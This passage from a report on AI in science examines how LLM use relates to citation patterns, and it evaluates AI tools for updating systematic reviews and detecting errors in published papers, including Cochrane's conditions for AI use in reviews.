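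Reference lists are an exception, having grown in all five disciplines. Since 2022, growth seems to have sped up in the health and life sciences while levelling off in computer science and physics. Bekkerman and colleagues suggest that biomedical researchers have begun using LLMs for literature reviews, but did not test this or measure which papers the longer lists contain.

The study is strong evidence against a sudden change across whole disciplines, but it could miss a slower or more local one. It has only three years of data after 2022, and it compares random pairs of papers, which rarely address the same question. If a discipline had 1,000 topics of equal size, only about 100 of 100,000 random pairs would share a topic. Papers on the same topic could therefore become much more alike while barely moving the average.

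*More of the same?* (2026) uses a measure that detects this better. It compares each paper with a reference sample of fixed size and looks for close matches, instead of averaging over random pairs. Papers with at least one match have become more common, and the largest increase came as scientists took up AI writing tools. Matches between passages that make essentially the same scientific claim have also increased. But the trend began before LLMs, which the paper describes as probably its latest cause.

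### Why laboratory and field results differ

The field studies of references show no shift toward famous or older work, although laboratory tests suggest there should be one. In the simulation by Alemohammad and colleagues, the newest papers made up 9.2% of those the models were shown, but six of the eight models gave them only 5.8% to 8.9% of their citations. However, those newest papers were written by models.

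Timing probably explains part of the difference. The *Science* data end in June 2024, and authors wrote many of the papers with chatbots that did not search the literature. Zhao and colleagues saw invented references rise most steeply around that time, which suggests that authors did not take references from AI in large numbers until then. Earlier adopters may have used AI mainly to improve their English. If so, the *Science* study is weak evidence about which papers AI chooses, and something else, such as a change of topic, made the references more recent. Chen and colleagues found no return to older work by 2026 in later data, but they could not separate AI's effect from authors' habits.

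How a tool finds papers also affects how recent they are. The famous papers that models recall from memory are seldom new, whereas a tool that searches, as Bing Chat could, can find recent work. But models share preferences even when they choose from a fixed list of papers, and search does not remove those preferences.

Authors also filter the references that AI suggests. *Citing Less Critically* replaced the human choice with a model's at every citation, whereas a real author might accept only a few suggestions. Suppose AI chose one in ten of an author's references, and its choices had twice as many citations as the ones they replaced. The average citation count, on the logarithmic scale that Kusumegi and colleagues used, would rise by about 7%. They could have detected a change of less than 1% on bioRxiv, so a 7% rise would have been obvious. If AI chose only one reference in a hundred,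 the rise would be about 0.7% and easy to miss.

Specialists know the famous papers in their field and would cite them anyway, so a model that suggests those papers has little effect on what they cite. It could affect newcomers more, which may be one reason why, in papers that contain invented references, the real references tend to be to work by highly cited researchers.

Self-selection could also hide an AI bias. If the scientists who adopt AI already prefer newer work, that preference could mask a modest pull from AI towards the classics.

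Finally, averages for individual authors can stay the same while their references overlap more. Suppose 100 authors write about a question on which there are 400 recent, little-cited papers, and each cites 20 of them. If they choose independently, any two authors share one reference on average (20 × 20 / 400). If an AI tool leads them all to choose from the same 100 papers, any two share four, and the field relies on a quarter as many papers. The measures in the *Science* study would not change, because the references would be just as new and, at the time of writing, just as little cited.

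Khan, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI?*, found that computer scientists' citations clustered somewhat more within world regions after ChatGPT's release. They compared two periods, so they could not establish that AI caused the change.

To detect overlap, researchers need to compare the references of different authors who write on the same question. Chen and colleagues propose randomly giving some authors access to AI for similar writing tasks, then recording which sources they consult, which they cite and how they use them. If several authors wrote on each question, the same trial could show whether AI users share more references than authors who do their own searches.

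## Trials of AI in updating evidence and finding errors

AI could also help researchers find out sooner that their field is wrong, by updating literature reviews as new trials appear and by finding mistakes that journal reviewers missed. Most of the evidence on how well it does these tasks comes from the teams that built the tools.

### Why reviews go out of date

A systematic review often takes more than a year, according to *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026). Reviewers spend much of that time screening tens of thousands of search results by hand to find the few studies that qualify. New studies keep appearing while they work, so a review can be out of date on the day it is published.

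Suppose a team starts updating its review every four years and takes a year to finish each update. If a trial is published just after one search, the team won't find it until the next search four years later, and won't publish the updated review for another year. For those five years, anyone who relies on the review gets a conclusion that doesn't take the trial into account.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research that found errors in about 15% of the data items reviewers copy out of studies, most of them minor, such as rounding errors. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) reports that when only one person screens the abstracts, as often happens in rapid reviews, the risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study is about 13%. An AI tool that makes mistakes can therefore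 still improve on current practice.

### Repeating Cochrane reviews with AI

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) introduced otto-SR, a University of Toronto system that uses language models to carry out a review from search to analysis. The revised paper reports four tests, two of which compared otto-SR with graduate-level researchers.

The first test measured screening accuracy on 32,357 search results from five reviews. Otto-SR found 96.7% of the eligible studies (its sensitivity) and correctly rejected 97.9% of the rest (its specificity). Human screeners found 81.7% and rejected 98.1%. In a search with 10,000 results, 50 of them eligible, otto-SR would miss about two eligible studies and the human screeners about nine, while each would let through about 200 irrelevant papers. The test counted the original review teams' decisions as correct, so if those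 teams overlooked any eligible studies, some of the papers otto-SR appeared to include wrongly may have been eligible.

In the second test, otto-SR extracted 93.1% of data points correctly, while the people extracted 79.7% correctly. The third test covered the risk of bias in 345 studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, otto-SR's judgements scored 0.98 against the reference for randomised trials but only 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests.

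otto-SR repeated and updated the main analysis of 12 Cochrane reviews, screening 146,276 search results. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and wrongly excluded none in about three-quarters of the reviews. In the new analyses, an effect became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. Cao says the system did about 12 work-years of work in two days, and calls its performance "superhuman".

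Some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original searches, so not all were necessarily oversights. According to Cao's first version, the original authors had probably missed a median of two studies per review. Two reviewers checked every discrepancy before the final analysis, so the changed results came from AI and people together, and the two days presumably exclude the checking.

Results changed in three of the 12 reviews (25%), but with so few reviews the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. A change in significance can also be less dramatic than it sounds, because the estimated effect may stay the same. For example, an estimated effect of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.11 is not statistically significant, but it becomes significant if extra studies cut the standard error to 0.09 without changing the estimate.

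The otto-SR team ran all these tests itself. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the team had not released the tool as of 2026, so outsiders could not repeat the tests with it.

Tests of other models on screening gave a wider range of results:

- *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tried three older models on five reviews. When they screened titles and abstracts, two of them found at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review, while the third found 77% to 89%.
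- *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap* reports a sensitivity of 82% to 93% on two questions about liver disease. The models did poorly when they had to write the review.
- *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* reports that a model found every study that a review finally included and would cut the screening work for each update by about 80%. Extracting data remained hard.

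Extraction is difficult partly because the tool has to identify which result the review needs. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* notes that some earlier systems took whatever outcome was listed as primary in a study, which may not be the one the review is about.

### Reviews that update themselves

In a living systematic review, the team keeps searching and adds new studies as they appear. Cochrane added its first chapter on such reviews to its handbook in November 2026. AI could make them much cheaper. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system that automates a whole meta-analysis, and suggests that its most promising use is to update good existing ones. That is a sensible place to start, because people have already made the difficult choices about the question and the criteria, and peer reviewers have examined them.

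In a test by its developers, AutoSynthesis produced a pooled estimate within 0.12 of the published one in Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 is commonly considered small, and an error of 0.12 could make it appear as 0.08, which is close to zero, or as 0.32.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of human-AI collaboration that reruns on a schedule. GPT-6.1 Sol checks each paper's details and screens its abstract, then GPT-6 Astra looks for the full text, decides whether the study qualifies and extracts the effect sizes. Claude Fable 5.1 re-checks a random sample of these decisions. A table records why the system accepted or rejected each paper, which makes its choices easier to audit than a chatbot's.

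Using another company's model as the auditor should catch some errors, but models from different companies shared most of their preferences in the knowledge-distillation test, and they may miss the same errors too. The system also makes its final decision only on papers it can obtain, which may favour free ones.

Constant updating also raises the risk of false positives. If a drug does nothing and a team tests for an effect after each of ten equal batches of evidence, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 19%, compared with 5% for a single test. Without a stricter threshold, a living review could report an effect one month and withdraw it a few months later, and other researchers might cite it in between.

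### Cochrane's conditions

In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence agreed a common position on the use of AI in reviews, written by Flemyng and colleagues. Review authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity. They remain responsible for the result, and people must oversee the AI's work.

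Authors must declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible or how certain the evidence is. They do not generally have to declare help with spelling or grammar. The declaration should give:

- the tool's name and version, and the date of use
- the parts of the review it affected
- evidence that it suits this particular review
- its limitations
- any interest the authors have in it

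The statement also suggests using AI as a second screener in rapid reviews. If a single human screener misses 13% of the relevant studies, a tool as sensitive as otto-SR misses 3.3%, and their errors are independent, only about 0.4% of the studies would be missed by both. They would probably both miss studies with vague abstracts, so the real gain would be smaller.

*What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026) lists reasons to reject a tool, including that the claims about its performance come only from its developers, as is currently the case for otto-SR. Cochrane currently expects review authors who use any tool based on a language model either to verify its output themselves or to test the tool within their own review.

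Few reviewers can judge a tool from published evidence. Tahmasebi and colleagues describe a 2022 survey of 253 people who produce reviews, health technology assessments and guidelines. Of these, 89% had used automation tools, but they often abandoned them. The biggest barrier was not knowing how well a tool worked.

Cochrane therefore began its own trial, the Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR). Like some drug trials, it compares several tools with one control group and can drop or add tools along the way. The control is the traditional method, in which two people do the work. Cochrane received 48 proposals for about 15 review updates and began with two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. It drops a tool if the measured result is worse than a minimum, or if even the most optimistic reading of the data falls short of a target:

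| Measure | Minimum | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies found in screening | 80% | 95% |
| Ineligible studies rejected at the full-text stage | 50% | 60% |
| Data items found in extraction | 92% | 97% |
| Major errors in extraction | At most 3% | At most 2% |

The human screeners in the otto-SR test, who scored 81.7%, would barely have met the first minimum and probably would have missed the target. Flemyng acknowledges that the field has not agreed on what is "good enough". The limits were at least set before the results, and neither tool's maker runs the trial. Cochrane aimed to have results in the latter part of 2026.

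### Searching for contradictions

In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) used their literature agent PaperQA2 to look for disagreements anywhere in the literature, including on topics that have no review to update. Their system, ContraCrow, lists the claims in a paper, searches for other work on each one, and rates on an 11-point scale how far that work contradicts it.

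ContraCrow examined about 35 claims in each of 93 randomly chosen biology papers and flagged an average of 2.34 claims per paper as contradicted. One paper, for example, had found that patients with colorectal cancer lived longer if their tumours contained more of the protein LEF1. A study published the next year found the opposite.

Experts who saw 100 of the flagged claims, along with the system's evidence and reasoning, agreed with 70% of them, which comes to 1.64 contradictions per paper. They were no more likely to agree when ContraCrow was more certain. Skarlinski and colleagues worried that the reasoning might have swayed the experts, so they also asked experts to judge claims from the same passages without seeing the reasoning. These experts agreed with ContraCrow on 60% of claims and with each other on 76%. The 60% includes claims that ContraCrow had not flagged, so it isn't directly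 comparable with the 70%, but it is not far above the 50% expected from guessing at random.

False alarms are a serious problem because most claims are not contradicted by anything. In an earlier test with made-up claims, ContraCrow wrongly flagged 7% of the true ones. At that rate, it would flag about 2.5 of 35 sound claims, slightly more than it flagged per paper. The experts' 70% agreement suggests that it did better on real papers, unless its reasoning persuaded them.

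Cost is a smaller obstacle. PaperQA2 cost $1 to $3 per query in 2024, so checking a paper with 35 claims would have cost roughly $35 to $105.

A real contradiction does not always mean that a paper is wrong. ContraCrow flagged a 1985 statement that a certain protein occurs only in the fluid inside cells, because later work found it elsewhere too. The statement was reasonable at the time. A list of contradictions is most useful for showing readers that a question is still in dispute, which ordinary AI summaries often fail to do.

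### Mistakes in published papers

Some errors can be found without consulting any other literature. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that uses GPT-5 to look for objective errors in a paper, such as a wrong formula or a table that disagrees with the text. GPT-5 then reviews the flagged errors, discards doubtful ones and marks those that might affect the paper's results or mislead readers. Checking a paper costs less than $0.50.

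The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper in 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. Bianchi and colleagues then examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them (83%). They judged 86 of the mistakes substantive. In one paper, an invalid step in a proof undermined three of the four main theoretical results. The false alarms came mostly from unusual notation and software that misread the page, for instance by losing a square root sign.

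The people who confirmed the flags had also built the checker. They chose only papers with at least one flag marked as potentially substantive, so the 83% may not hold for other papers. To see what the checker missed, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and it found 60% of them.

Other tests suggest that success depends heavily on the model and the type of error. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on 145 verified errors. The better one found 14% to 18% with an ordinary review prompt and 25% when told to verify the paper. With the ordinary prompt, neither model found any of the errors that reversed a trend, the kind most likely to mislead a reader about a finding. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), by Google researchers, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro alone found more than half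 of 29 real errors in equations and proofs.

Human reviewers set a modest standard for AI error detection. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which experts missed major errors and recommended flawed papers for publication.

The main expense is checking the flags. The 2,500 papers cost at most $1,250 to scan and produced about 11,650 flags. If a specialist needs 15 minutes per flag, checking them all would take about 2,900 hours. At the rates in the 60 papers, roughly 2,000 flags would be false alarms and only about one in four would point to a substantive mistake. A journal that sent every flag to its authors unchecked would leave the checking to them and wrongly accuse some of them of errors.

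### From a flag to a correction

Finding a mistake has no effect until somebody acts on it, and these projects offer almost no evidence that anybody did. The otto-SR results describe how 12 analyses change when they include more studies, but they do not show that Cochrane revised the 12 reviews. Bianchi and colleagues do not report contacting the flawed papers' authors or how many corrections followed. Skarlinski and colleagues did not trace whether later papers took account of the contradictions they found.

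After a tool flags a published mistake, an expert has to confirm it, somebody has to tell the authors or the journal, the journal has to publish a notice, and the notice has to reach later authors. AI has made the initial search much less work, but when people have corrected the literature, most of the delay has come after that step. The hydroxychloroquine retraction, for example, took more than four years. More flags could slow journals down if editors have to sort thousands of them.

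To measure the effect of reporting errors, researchers could send journals a randomly chosen half of a set of confirmed mistakes and report the rest a year later. If the first half had more corrections by then, and fewer new papers repeating the mistakes, the reports would have made a difference.

Updating a systematic review takes far fewer steps, because the team that finds a new trial can rewrite the conclusion itself. Cochrane requires people to check the AI's work, which adds time, but two weeks of checking would still be much faster than a year of screening. The new version then has to reach readers, some of whom will have saved the old one or will get it from an AI tool that has not been updated.

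Authors can correct their own drafts without anyone else's permission. Bianchi and colleagues examined the checker's advice on 240 confirmed mistakes. It proposed fixes for 207, of which 157 were correct, so an author who used it before submission would have had a correct fix for about two-thirds of the mistakes. Some conferences have also begun to look for errors during peer review. The AI conference AAAI added AI-written reviews to its human ones for 2026, according to *FLAWS*. A mistake corrected before publication never enters the literature, so no later paper has to be corrected for it.
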